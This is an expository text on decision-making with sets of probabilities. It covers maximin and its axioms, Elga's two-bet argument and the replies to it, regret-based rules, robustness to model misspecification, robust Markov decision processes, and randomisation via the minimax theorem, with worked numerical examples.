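The usual justification for maximin is a theorem published in 1989. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start with an agent's preferences and assume nothing about its beliefs. The agent compares *acts*, each of which assigns a lottery with known odds to every state of the world. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries in each state. If payoffs are in units of utility, a half-and-half mix is worth the same as half of each ticket. The theorem has five main axioms:

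- *Order*: the agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive.
- *Continuity*: if the agent ranks three acts from best to worst, some mix of the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other mix is worse.
- *Monotonicity*: an act that gives at least as good an outcome as another in every state is at least as good overall.
- *Certainty-independence*: the agent's preference between two acts stays the same if it mixes both of them, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state.
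- *Uncertainty aversion*: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, any mix of them is at least as good as either.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks acts by their lower expected utility for some utility function and some credal set. If the agent also prefers at least one act to another, the credal set is unique.

Certainty-independence replaces the classical independence axiom, which requires a preference between two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with any third act. (In Savage's theory, which doesn't use lotteries, the sure-thing principle plays the same role.) The three gifts show why maximin needs the weaker axiom. The gambler prefers h, worth at least 40 cents, to f, worth at least 30, but mixing each equally with g reverses the preference. Half of f and half of g pays 50 cents for sure, while half of h and half of g pays 20 cents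 on heads and 70 on tails, so its lower expectation is 35 cents. Mixing with a sure amount can't reverse the preference, because a sure amount has the same expected value under every distribution. The Ellsberg choices violate classical independence in the same way.

The proof also shows where the credal set comes from. On acts that don't depend on the state, certainty-independence is ordinary independence, which yields a utility function. Every other act gets the utility of the sure lottery that the agent finds equally good. The axioms ensure that these values meet the conditions for coherent buying prices in Walley's theory. For each act, Gilboa and Schmeidler find a distribution under which that act's expected utility equals its assigned value and no other act's expected utility is below its own. The credal set is the smallest closed convex set that contains all these distributions.

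The theorem assumes that the agent is averse to uncertainty and doesn't prove that anyone ought to be. Its set of probabilities is inferred from the agent's choices, so it reflects the agent's caution as well as its evidence. Suppose an agent thinks the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and values each bet at the average of the bet's lower expectation and its expected value for a fair coin. This agent makes the same choices as a maximin agent whose set runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so nobody could tell from their bets which of them held the wider range of opinions.

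### Elga's two bets

A rule that works for single choices may still fail over a sequence of choices. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses such a sequence to argue that a perfectly rational agent never has a credal set with more than one member. A bookmaker offers an agent two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other. On bet A, the agent loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. On bet B, it wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered both bets, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H between the offers. Its probability p for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8.

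| Bets accepted | Result if H is true | Result if H is false | Expected value | Range of expected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | +$5 | +$5 | 5 | 5 |
| A only | −$10 | +$15 | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.50 |
| B only | +$15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 | −7.50 to 10 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a single probability accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. Elga's main premise is that every perfectly rational agent accepts at least one of the bets, because refusing both leaves it $5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not it rains. But an agent that applies maximin to each bet separately refuses both, because the expected value could be as low as −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance permit both refusals but don't require them.

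Elga also considers stricter rules. Under the midpoint rule, the agent bets as if its probability were the middle of the range, here 0.45. It never refuses both bets, but it must assign a value of exactly $45 to a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga objects that it is strange for evidence too weak to determine a probability to determine an exact price. The same objection applies to minimax expected regret. For simple bets on H, an agent that follows this rule bets as if its probability were 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or about 0.47. It therefore accepts both A and B and values the ticket at about $47.06.

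Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that the agent knows bet B is coming and should consider it when deciding about A. He proves that a maximin agent that does this never refuses both. With the range from 0.1 to 0.8, the agent reasons backwards:

1. If it has refused A, accepting B could be worth −$7.50 and refusing is worth nothing, so it would refuse B and end with nothing.
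2. If it has accepted A, refusing B leaves it with a bet that could be worth −$5, while accepting B brings a certain $5, so it would accept B.
3. Its first choice is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so it accepts A, and then B.

For other ranges, the argument depends on the lower probability of H. If this is above 0.4, an agent that has refused A will accept B. If it is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a lower expectation of at most zero, while accepting A leads to at least $5. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and expects to keep them, to remember its first choice, and to follow maximin at the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made a similar point, and Elga has acknowledged it in an erratum.

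Chandler's reply does not work for the permissive rules, which still allow an agent to refuse both bets. Suppose an E-admissible agent thinks that, whatever it does about A, it is equally likely to accept or refuse B. If p is 0.8, accepting A is worth $5 if the agent then accepts B and −$5 if it refuses B, which averages to zero. Refusing A is worth $10 or nothing in the same two cases, which averages to $5. E-admissibility therefore permits the agent to refuse A. When B arrives, the agent can refuse again, because B is worth −$7.50 if p is 0.1. Different distributions justify the two refusals. Maximality and interval dominance permit everything E-admissibility does, so they also allow both refusals.

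Levi accepted this result because he thought an agent need not use the same distribution for two different decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that Elga assumes too much about rational choice, and that a reasonable rule may permit the agent to refuse both bets. They add that the rule Chandler defends has counterintuitive results in other problems, and that Elga's argument, if it worked, would prove that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. These replies show that credal sets can be a reasonable model of belief. They are less convincing as a defence of the choice itself, because the agent knew of a way to be $5 better off and had nothing to gain by giving it up.

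The agent could instead choose among whole plans, which are the four rows of the table. All five rules then exclude "neither", because "both" pays $5 more in every case. This works if the agent can commit itself at the start. Without a commitment, an agent that planned to accept only B has already refused A when B arrives. It can then win or lose the same amounts as someone who was offered only B, and maximality lets that person refuse. If the agent must accept B anyway, its past choice binds it for reasons unrelated to anything it can still gain. A maximin agent doesn't face this difficulty here, because its best plan is to accept both, and it still wants B after accepting A. But new evidence between the two choices can make a maximin agent abandon its plan, and Teddy Seidenfeld has criticised the rule because it can lead an agent to pay to avoid free information.

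### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Suppose the gambler knows nothing about a coin, so its credal set contains every chance of heads from zero to one. It can choose either a ticket that pays $1,000 on heads or one cent for sure. The ticket's lower expectation is zero, so a maximin gambler takes the cent. A gambler that minimises its largest expected regret takes the ticket, because its expected regret for doing so is at most a cent.

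Defenders of maximin blame the set of probabilities for this. A gambler who could rule out chances of heads below, say, one in 50,000 would take the ticket, because its lower expectation would then be two cents. Total ignorance is an extreme belief that few people hold about any real coin. However, real environments can contain disasters that are very hard to rule out.

Suppose the gambler is playing a slot machine and a meteor may be about to hit the building. If the meteor misses, playing is worth 10 and going home is worth 1. If it hits, both are worth 0. When the credal set includes a probability distribution that makes a hit certain, both options have a lower expectation of 0, so maximin doesn't distinguish between them. Troffaes's definitions avoid this particular result because he first discards any option if another does at least as well in every outcome and better in at least one,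 which rules out going home.

Infra-Bayesianism has a more general remedy. The agent can put ordinary probabilities on several hypotheses, each with its own credal set, and rank its options by the weighted average of their lower expectations. If it gives 95% to the hypothesis that the meteor misses and 5% to the hypothesis that it hits, playing is worth 9.5 and going home 0.95. The second hypothesis adds the same amount to every option's value, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The agent's choice depends only on hypotheses under which its actions make a difference, so a hypothesis of guaranteed bliss wouldn't affect it either.

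The choice is harder when the disaster leaves small differences between the options. Suppose the gambler could say goodbye to its family at home, which would be worth 0.1 even if the meteor hits. Neither option is now better in every outcome. If the credal set includes a certain hit, the gambler goes home under maximin, giving up 9 units if the meteor misses to gain 0.1 if it hits. With the 95% and 5% weights, playing is worth 9.5 and going home 0.955, so the gambler plays. It would go home only if it gave the meteor a probability above about 98.9%. An upper limit on the chance of a hit can also make the gambler play. If the set contains every chance of a hit from zero to 50%, the lowest expected value is 5 for playing and 0.55 for going home.

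This answer is sound, but it relies on numbers that the agent may not have. Someone has to decide that the meteor gets 5%, or that its chance is at most one half, and sets of probabilities are meant for cases where the evidence doesn't support such numbers. Economists have also proposed penalising unlikely worst cases instead of excluding them, but then someone has to choose the size of the penalty. Even a 5% chance of disaster can justify a precaution if taking it does little harm in the ordinary case. Phoning home between spins might lower utility by 0.001 if the meteor misses and raise it by 0.1 if it hits, and any agent that maximises expected utility with the same weights would also make the call.

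### Regret and weighted regret

A regret minimiser is less easily swayed by a possible disaster, because regret counts only what a better choice would have gained. In the case of the goodbye, the gambler's regret is at most 0.1 if it plays and at most 9 if it goes home, so it plays. But regret depends on which options are available. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) illustrates this with a robot that falls down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake is broken, which the customer will tolerate, but if they are fifteen feet high, ten are broken, which the customer won't. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the box and check before deciding, at a loss of 4,999 units.

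| Option | Payoff with 1 broken | Payoff with 10 broken | Largest regret with three options | Largest regret with four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| continue for double stakes | 20,000 | −20,000 | not offered | 20,000 |

When a regret-minimising robot can continue, go back or check the box, it checks. If it is also offered the chance to continue for double the stakes, it declines but now continues without checking. The new option raises the payoff it could have had with one broken cake, so it would regret caution more. A maximin robot goes back in both cases. Over several decisions, the robot must also decide whether to keep counting options it can no longer take when it calculates regret. Halpern and Leung's later *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*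 (2015) allows the options used to calculate regret to differ from those still open.

Each rule violates a different axiom. Maximin rankings don't depend on the list of options, but they violate classical independence. Regret rankings can change with the list, but they satisfy a form of independence in which mixing every option on the list with the same act leaves the ranking unchanged.

Halpern and Leung attach a weight between 0 and 1 to each distribution in the set, with at least one weight equal to 1. The agent multiplies each distribution's expected regret by its weight and takes the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary minimax expected regret. When the agent receives evidence, it multiplies each distribution's weight by the probability that distribution gave to the evidence, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 again.

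Suppose both of the robot's hypotheses start with weight 1, and a passer-by tells it that the first 100 cakes are intact. The probability of this was 0.9 if one cake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of the ten-cake hypothesis falls to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret of continuing then falls from 10,000 to about 3,900. The largest weighted regret of checking stays at 4,999, because it comes from the one-cake hypothesis, whose weight is still 1. The robot therefore now continues. Without weights, the report would not change the robot's decision, because each hypothesis would still imply the same number of broken cakes, even if the passer-by had vouched for the first 990.

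The agent looks only for the largest weighted value and never adds the values up, so the weights are not a probability distribution over the hypotheses. As evidence accumulates from a stable source, such as repeated tosses of one coin, all the weight shifts to the distributions closest to the true one, and the rule approaches expected utility. Halpern and Leung stress that updating the weights this way is appropriate only for a stable source. If the coin's bias can change every round, past tosses don't show which distribution will produce the next one, and an adversary could behave well until the agent had dismissed the hypothesis that describes it. Weighted regret is therefore best suited to an agent that doesn't know a fixed fact.

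### Why maximin suits an agent that learns

If the true distribution is in the credal set, an agent using maximin gets an average payoff of at least the lower expectation of the option it chose, and no other option guarantees more. This guarantee makes maximin a good fit for Kosoy and Appel's aim of an agent that can exploit any simple property of its environment.

The sequence of paired bits shows why the choice of benchmark matters for learning. Betting only on the repeats guarantees the gambler $50 in 100 flips, whereas someone who knew the whole sequence in advance would win $100. Measured against that person, the gambler's regret grows by $50 every 100 flips, and no policy can guarantee less, because the odd-numbered bits might be fair coin tosses. This regret would not show whether the gambler had learned anything. If the benchmark is instead the $50 that maximin guarantees, a gambler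 that doesn't know about the repeats at first can discover them and approach the benchmark.

E-admissibility guarantees no such minimum. Because the set contains the all-heads sequence, the rule permits the gambler to bet on heads at every odd-numbered flip as well, which lowers the guaranteed amount to zero. Maximin's guarantee covers only distributions in the set. If one repeat in a hundred fails, the hypothesis of perfect repetition is false, and the $50 is no longer certain.

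## What if every model the agent has is only roughly right?

An agent can allow for small errors in a model, such as an occasional failed repeat in the sequence of paired bits. It starts with a model it doesn't fully trust, called the *reference model*, and adds every distribution close to it. The resulting set depends on how the agent measures closeness and how much distance it allows.

### Two kinds of neighbourhood

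A *contamination set* lets a share e of the probability go anywhere. If Q is the reference model, the set contains every distribution

P = (1 − e)Q + eS,

where S can be any distribution at all. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, explain the motive: small changes to a statistical model can greatly change the conclusions drawn from data, so a cautious statistician prefers methods that still work reasonably well if the model is only approximately true. The worst S puts all its probability on the outcome that pays least. The lower expectation of a gamble f is therefore

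(1 − e) E_Q[f] + e × (the smallest payoff of f).

Suppose a bet pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and the reference model is a fair coin. If e is 0.1, the lower expectation is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45.

A *relative-entropy ball* around Q contains every distribution P whose relative entropy, R(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), is at most a chosen radius. If P gives heads a chance p and Q is the fair coin, R(P, Q) is p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)), which is about 0.005 if p is 0.45 and about 0.020 if p is 0.4. A ball of radius 0.02 therefore gives the bet a lower expectation of about 0.40, and one of radius 0.005 gives about 0.45, the same as the contamination set.

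Two sets that give the same lower expectation for this bet can give very different ones for other bets, because relative entropy is infinite if P gives positive probability to anything that Q rules out. Perfect repetition rules out a failed repeat, so a ball around it allows no failures, whatever its radius. A gambler who bets on 50 repeats would count on winning $50. With a contamination set that lets each repeat fail with a chance of up to 1%, the lower expectation is $49. But contamination also gives the full share e to the worst outcome, even if the reference model gives that outcome no probability. If some outcome would cost the gambler $1,000, a 1% contamination set subtracts $10 for it.

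### A price for distance

A ball treats all its members alike and ignores everything outside. The economists Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, describe an alternative in which every distribution counts, but less so the further it is from the reference model. An option with utility u is worth

V = min over all P of { E_P[u] + t R(P, Q) },

where t is a positive number. It is as if an opponent picks P to hurt the agent but pays t for each unit of relative entropy. A small t makes distortions cheap, so it represents strong doubt about the model. The minimum has a closed form:

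V = −t ln E_Q[exp(−u/t)].

Hansen and Sargent derive it with a Lagrange multiplier. For finitely many outcomes, four steps of algebra are enough.

1. Let Z = E_Q[exp(−u/t)], and define a new distribution P\*(x) = Q(x) exp(−u(x)/t)/Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(x) = −t ln Z − t ln(P\*(x)/Q(x)).
3. Averaging this under any P and adding the penalty gives E_P[u] + t R(P, Q) = −t ln Z + t Σ P(x) [ln(P(x)/Q(x)) − ln(P\*(x)/Q(x))]. The Q(x) terms cancel, which leaves −t ln Z + t R(P, P\*).
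4. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The smallest value is therefore −t ln Z, and the opponent reaches it by choosing P\*.

P\* multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that grows as the outcome's utility falls. For the even bet, Z is (1 + exp(−1/t))/2.

| t | Z | Chance of winning under P\* | Value of the bet | Choice between the bet and a sure 0.4 |
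|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.509 | 0.018 | 0.17 | sure 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.684 | 0.269 | 0.38 | sure 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.475 | 0.49 | bet |

The sure 0.4 is worth 0.4 for every t, because it doesn't depend on the probabilities. The bet's value approaches 0.5 as t grows and zero as t shrinks, and the gambler switches to the bet when t rises to about 1.2.

Because V is a minimum, E_P[u] is at least V − t R(P, Q) for every P. This guarantee weakens steadily as R(P, Q) grows, whereas a ball gives the same guarantee everywhere inside it and none outside. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, show how the two approaches are related. At t = 1, the penalised worst case is a 27% chance of winning, which has a relative entropy of 0.11 and is also the worst member of a ball with that radius. If the bet pays 2 instead of 1, the penalised worst case moves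 to a 12% chance but the worst member of the ball stays the same, so no single radius matches a given t in every decision.

Unlike maximin, the penalised rule can also reverse a preference when the stakes change. At t = 1 the gambler prefers a sure 0.4 to the bet, but if the payoffs of both options are halved, the bet is worth about 0.22 and the gambler prefers it to a sure 0.2. Halving the payoffs amounts to mixing each option equally with a sure zero, so the reversal violates certainty-independence, one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini replaced that axiom with a weaker one, which requires a preference between two mixtures to survive a change in the sure option they share only if the proportions stay fixed. This allows doubt about a model to matter more when the stakes are higher.

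With one reference model, though, Hansen and Sargent point out that the penalised rule ranks options exactly as expected utility does under Q, with −exp(−u/t) as the utility function. Nobody could tell from the gambler's bets whether it distrusted its model or disliked risk, and the gambler still couldn't make both of the common choices for Ellsberg's urn.

### Which model is right, and whether any is

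*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty, following earlier work by Hansen and Marinacci. *Risk* is uncertainty about the outcome when the agent has one probability distribution. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which distribution in a set is correct, assuming that one of them is. *Misspecification* adds the possibility that no distribution in the set is correct.

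Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Making decisions under model misspecification*, give a rule that treats the last two separately. The agent begins with a set M of *structured models*, which it has substantive reasons to consider, such as the climate models available to a policymaker. All other distributions are *unstructured*, and they serve only to test what happens if the structured models are wrong. An option f is worth

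V(f) = min over all P of { E_P[u(f)] + min over Q in M of c(P, Q) },

where c(P, Q) is a measure of distance that is zero only if P and Q are the same. If c is t times relative entropy, V(f) is the smallest value of −t ln E_Q[exp(−u(f)/t)] for any Q in M.

Suppose the gambler has two models of the coin, one giving heads a chance of 0.5 and the other 0.4. If it fully trusts the first, the even bet is worth 0.5. If it thinks one of them is right but doesn't know which, maximin gives 0.4. If it doubts both and t is 1, the bet is worth about 0.29. The gambler would then take a sure 0.35 over the bet, although the bet is worth at least 0.4 under either model.

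Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, within their theory, an agent follows its models whenever they agree in this way if and only if it applies maximin to M. They conclude that an agent using maximin over a set of structured models doubts which one is right but does not fear that all are wrong. This conclusion depends on how the agent built its set. A relative-entropy ball around one model is also a credal set, and maximin over it guards against misspecification, at least up to the ball's radius. Even an agent that fears all its models are wrong follows them in one respect if it uses relative entropy. When every model assigns one event at least as high a probability as another, the agent is willing to bet on the first event.

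The theory derives the rule from two rankings. The agent's considered ranking puts f above g only if the penalised value of f is at least as high for every structured model, so it leaves some pairs unranked. A second ranking, which governs choice, must rank every pair. An axiom called caution connects the two by requiring the agent to choose a sure amount unless the considered ranking puts the uncertain option at least as high. The rule takes the minimum over M because of this axiom. Without it, the agent can average over the models. With equal weights on the two models of the coin, one such rule values the bet at about 0.34, halfway between 0.38 and 0.29. If the agent thinks no model is true, these weights cannot be probabilities that each model is true. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues interpret them as probabilities that each model is the best fit to the truth.

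### Doubt at every step

Many decisions involve a sequence of actions. In a *Markov decision process*, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state s and the action a. Let r(s, a) be the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, the weight of the next step's value relative to this one's. If the agent knows the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the highest value V(s) it can achieve from each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

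V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }.

A *robust Markov decision process* has a set of distributions K(s, a) for each state and action instead of a single one. The agent assumes the worst member each time:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over P in K(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) }.

With finitely many states and γ below 1, the agent can start with any guess for V, compute the right-hand side for every state, and use the results as its next guess. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

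The equation gives the true worst case only if the sets are *rectangular*, which means that the distribution at one state and action puts no restriction on the distribution at any other. Suppose the gambler wins a dollar if a coin lands heads and then tails, and the chance of heads, p, is between 0.3 and 0.7. Working backwards without discounting, the position after a head is worth 30 cents, because the chance of tails could be as low as 0.3. The chance of the first head could also be 0.3, so the game is worth 9 cents. This calculation uses p = 0.7 for the second flip and p = 0.3 for the first. If both flips use the same coin, the gambler wins with probability p(1 − p), which is never below 0.21. A gambler who relied on the equation would sell the game for 15 cents, although it is worth at least 21. Nine cents is the right answer if somebody can swap the coin between flips. (Rectangularity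 also helps to keep an agent's plans consistent when evidence arrives.)

A relative-entropy ball around a whole sequence of events isn't rectangular either, because its radius limits the total distortion across the sequence. An opponent who distorts the early steps can therefore distort the later ones less. Hansen and colleagues restore a Bellman equation by adding the amount of distortion still allowed to the state. The penalised rule doesn't need this extra variable, because it penalises each distortion as it occurs.

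### How large should the neighbourhood be?

A larger neighbourhood covers more errors but gives a weaker guarantee. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if the agent allows for too many ways of being wrong, there may be little of value left to say about the decision.

One way to set the radius is to include the models that are hard to distinguish from the reference model using the available data. Relative entropy is convenient for this because it is the average rate at which evidence accumulates against Q when P is true. A coin with a 40% chance of heads is at a distance of about 0.02 from a fair one. After 50 flips of the 40% coin, the log odds against the fair coin average about 1, or odds of less than three to one. After 500 flips, they average about 10, or more than 20,000 to one. An agent therefore has reason to keep the 40% coin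 in its set after 50 flips, but little reason to after 500 flips that look fair.

This method can justify including a model on the grounds that the data don't rule it out, but it can't show that the set contains the true environment. Past data are also weak evidence about an environment that is about to change. Hansen and colleagues don't want doubt to disappear just because the record grows, so they allow alternatives that are hard to detect in any finite record, even though an infinite one would reveal them. Absolute continuity over the whole future then fails, so the agent's beliefs need not merge with the truth.

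An agent with data from several sources can use the differences between them instead. In Caprio and colleagues' credal learning theory, a learner has several datasets, each from its own unknown distribution, and needs a rule that will predict well on data from another. It can fit a model to each dataset, contaminate each model, and take the smallest convex set containing the results. If two datasets suggest chances of heads of 0.4 and 0.6, and the learner contaminates each model by 10%, the chance of heads in the new dataset can lie anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64. Much of that range comes from variation the learner has observed, but the learner must still choose the 10%.

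How the credal set is constructed matters a lot. Another of their methods sets the lower probability of each outcome to its smallest positive frequency in any dataset, so that no observed outcome gets a lower probability of zero. In their example, one dataset consists of three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and another of six 5s and two 6s. The number 4 gets a lower probability of 1/3, although it never appears in the second dataset, so the set excludes that dataset's own frequencies. Their bounds on prediction error assume that the credal set contains the distribution of the new data. Variation among past datasets can make that assumption plausible, but can't establish it for a new source that differs from all of them.

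The third option is judgement. An engineer may know that a sensor drifts, or that a competitor is about to enter a market, before any data show it. Judgement can therefore justify a wider set than the data suggest, but the exact radius can still be criticised as falsely precise, like the end points of any other interval.

No method protects an agent from an environment outside its neighbourhood. If the gambler uses a ball of radius 0.02 around the fair coin against the contrarian machine, it thinks the even bet is worth at least 0.40 on either side, but it wins nothing. The penalised rule does no better, because the machine's output on each flip has a relative entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, from the fair coin. At t = 1 the guarantee is therefore 0.38 − 0.69 = −0.31, which is uninformative for a bet that can't lose money. A ball large enough to include the machine's behaviour would include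 every possible chance of heads, so the bet's lower expectation would be zero.

The agent can do better if it knows which parts of its model to trust. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, observe that realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions. Most work on learning in robust Markov decision processes nevertheless uses balls around a central model, and assumes that the agent trains on that model, usually an accurate simulation. Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions and study agents that must learn from the real environment which sets are correct. In one of their examples, a household robot can use fixed probabilities to describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but it needs a wide set of probabilities for people's behaviour, partly because people may react to what it has done before.

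## When does choosing at random protect an agent?

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. A maximin gambler prefers a guaranteed 40 cents to a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and also to one that pays $1 on tails. The gambler no longer prefers the 40 cents if they can pick between the tickets at random. The reason comes from the theory of two-player games.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, the matcher wins a dollar from her opponent if the two pennies show the same side and pays him a dollar if they differ. If she always shows heads, an opponent who knows this can show tails and win every time. Always showing tails is no better, so the most she can guarantee with a fixed choice is −$1 per round.

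A *mixed strategy* leaves the choice to a random device with fixed odds. If the matcher shows heads with probability q, her expected payoff is 2q − 1 dollars when her opponent shows heads and 1 − 2q when he shows tails. At q = 0.6, she loses an average of 20 cents a game if he always shows tails. At q = 1/2, both expected payoffs are zero, so he can't make her lose on average, even if he knows her odds. He can likewise keep her expected payoff at zero by tossing his own penny.

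### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same balance exists in every two-player game in which each player has finitely many actions and one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(a, b) be the agent's payoff when it takes action a and its opponent takes action b, and let m and n be mixed strategies for the agent and the opponent. The *minimax theorem* states that

max over m of min over b of Σ m(a) u(a, b) = min over n of max over a of Σ n(b) u(a, b).

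The left side is the most the agent can guarantee if it must announce its odds first, and the right side is what it can get if the opponent must announce first. Announcing first is never an advantage, so the left side cannot exceed the right. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, so announcing the best odds first does no harm. This fails without mixed strategies, because a matcher who must announce a fixed choice gets −$1, while one who hears her opponent's fixed choice gets $1.

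Abraham Wald extended the idea from games to statistics, with nature in the role of the opponent. For a maximin agent with finitely many options and outcomes, the opponent's move is to pick a distribution from the credal set K. If u_a is the payoff of option a, the theorem becomes

max over m of min over P in K of Σ m(a) E_P[u_a] = min over P in K of max over a of E_P[u_a].

A distribution that reaches the minimum on the right is called *least favourable*. It is the member of K under which the best option is worth the least.

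Of the three gifts, f pays $1 on heads, g pays $1 on tails, and h pays 40 cents either way. If the gambler tosses its own fair penny to choose between f and g, the expected value is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 dollars, where p is the chance that the coin that determines the payouts lands heads. This equals 50 cents whatever p is, which is more than the 40 cents from h.

We can also use these gifts to see why the theorem is true, by listing each option's expected value at the two endpoints of the credal set, p = 0.3 and p = 0.7.

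1. The lists are (0.3, 0.7) for f, (0.7, 0.3) for g and (0.4, 0.4) for h. A mixed strategy's list is a weighted average of these three, so the lists of all mixed strategies fill a triangle.
2. The best guarantee is the highest value that both entries of some list can reach. It is 0.5, from the fair penny's list (0.5, 0.5).
3. No point of the triangle has both entries above 0.5. A straight line must therefore separate the triangle from the region where both entries are above 0.5, because both shapes are convex. Here it is the line on which the two entries add up to 1.
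4. The line gives the two corners equal weight. The equal average of p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 is p = 0.5, and under that distribution no strategy is worth more than 0.5.

The general proof follows the same steps, with more corners and a flat boundary in place of the line. The weights are never negative, so they define an average of the corners. The set must be convex for that average to belong to it. If the gambler thought that the chance of heads was either 0.3 or 0.7, with nothing in between, the left side of the equation would still be 0.5, but the right side would be 0.7, because at each chance one of the tickets is worth 70 cents.

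Mixing cannot improve on an option that is still the best one available under the distribution that is worst for it. Suppose the tails ticket pays $2, so that its expected value is 2 − 2p. Alone it guarantees 60 cents. Taking f two times in three and the $2 ticket one time in three pays 67 cents on average whichever side comes up, and the least favourable chance of heads is 2/3. But if the gambler knew that the chance of heads was at most 0.6, the $2 ticket would guarantee 80 cents and would be the better ticket throughout the range, so any chance of taking f instead would lower the guarantee.

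### Why a Bayesian never needs a coin

A Bayesian agent with a single probability distribution values a mixed strategy at the weighted average of its options' expected values. This average cannot exceed the highest of those values, so some fixed option is always at least as good. The agent may still randomise to break a tie, with no expected gain.

By the minimax theorem, the maximin gambler's guarantee of 50 cents equals the most that a Bayesian expects if its prior is the least favourable distribution, p = 0.5. That Bayesian values f, g and every mixture of them at 50 cents, so it has no reason to prefer the fair penny, the strategy that guarantees this amount. If it takes f and the true chance of heads is 0.3, its expected payoff is only 30 cents. If its prior moves to 0.51, it strictly prefers f.

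The least favourable distribution also depends on the options. For the same coin, it gives heads a probability of 1/2 when the tails ticket pays $1 and 2/3 when it pays $2. A Bayesian who wanted the maximin value in both problems would have to change its opinion of the coin when the prizes changed, and solve the maximin problem to find out what to believe.

Someone who sees only one decision may still be unable to tell the two agents apart. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, describe an earlier result that Kuzmics derived from a theorem of Wald's. If a person can randomise and commit to the result, and never picks an option when another is better in every state, then in any decision problem their choice maximises expected utility under some prior. A person makes Ellsberg's choices only if they cannot or will not randomise in this way.

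### Before or after the toss

The 50-cent value also depends on the order of moves. Suppose an opponent sets the coin's bias after seeing how the gambler's penny landed. If the penny picks f, the opponent sets the chance of heads to 0.3, and if it picks g, to 0.7. The gambler's ticket is then worth 30 cents either way, and h is the better choice. But an opponent who knows only that the penny is fair cannot bring the value below 50 cents. The odds can be public, but randomising protects the gambler here only if the penny's result stays secret until the opponent has moved.

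The two cases correspond to different credal sets over the penny and the coin together. The mixture is worth 50 cents if every distribution in the set makes the penny and the coin independent, and 30 cents if the set also contains distributions in which the coin's bias depends on the penny.

In 1961, Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to criticise the common choices for Ellsberg's urn, which are red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". He combined the four bets into two packages. In each package, a fair coin toss determines which bet the person holds.

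| Package | Bet if the coin lands heads | Bet if the coin lands tails | Chance of winning, given any colour of ball | Average of the two bets' lower expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | black or yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | black | red or yellow | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Whichever side the coin shows, package A gives the person the bet they prefer, so it seems they should prefer A to B. But whether the ball is red, black or yellow, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin. If the ball is red, for example, A wins on heads and B wins on tails. The packages are therefore equally good whichever ball is drawn, and Raiffa concluded that the original preferences were a mistake. Ellsberg answered in his doctoral thesis that the packages changed the problem he had posed.

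The last two columns show where they differ. Averaging over the coin first, separately for each colour of ball, makes the packages equal. Taking the worst case for each side of the coin first makes A far better, because this allows the urn to hold no black balls when the coin lands heads and no yellow balls when it lands tails. One urn can't have both compositions, so that calculation is too pessimistic unless somebody can change the urn after the toss.

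### Can people hedge with their own coin?

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, raises three objections to Raiffa's argument. First, it assumes that the person thinks the coin toss removes the uncertainty, whereas Saito considers it just as legitimate to take the worst case separately for each side of the coin. Second, it works only if the person has a large enough choice of bets, and Ellsberg never let anyone freely choose both a colour and an urn. Third, it assumes that the person will stick to the result of the toss.

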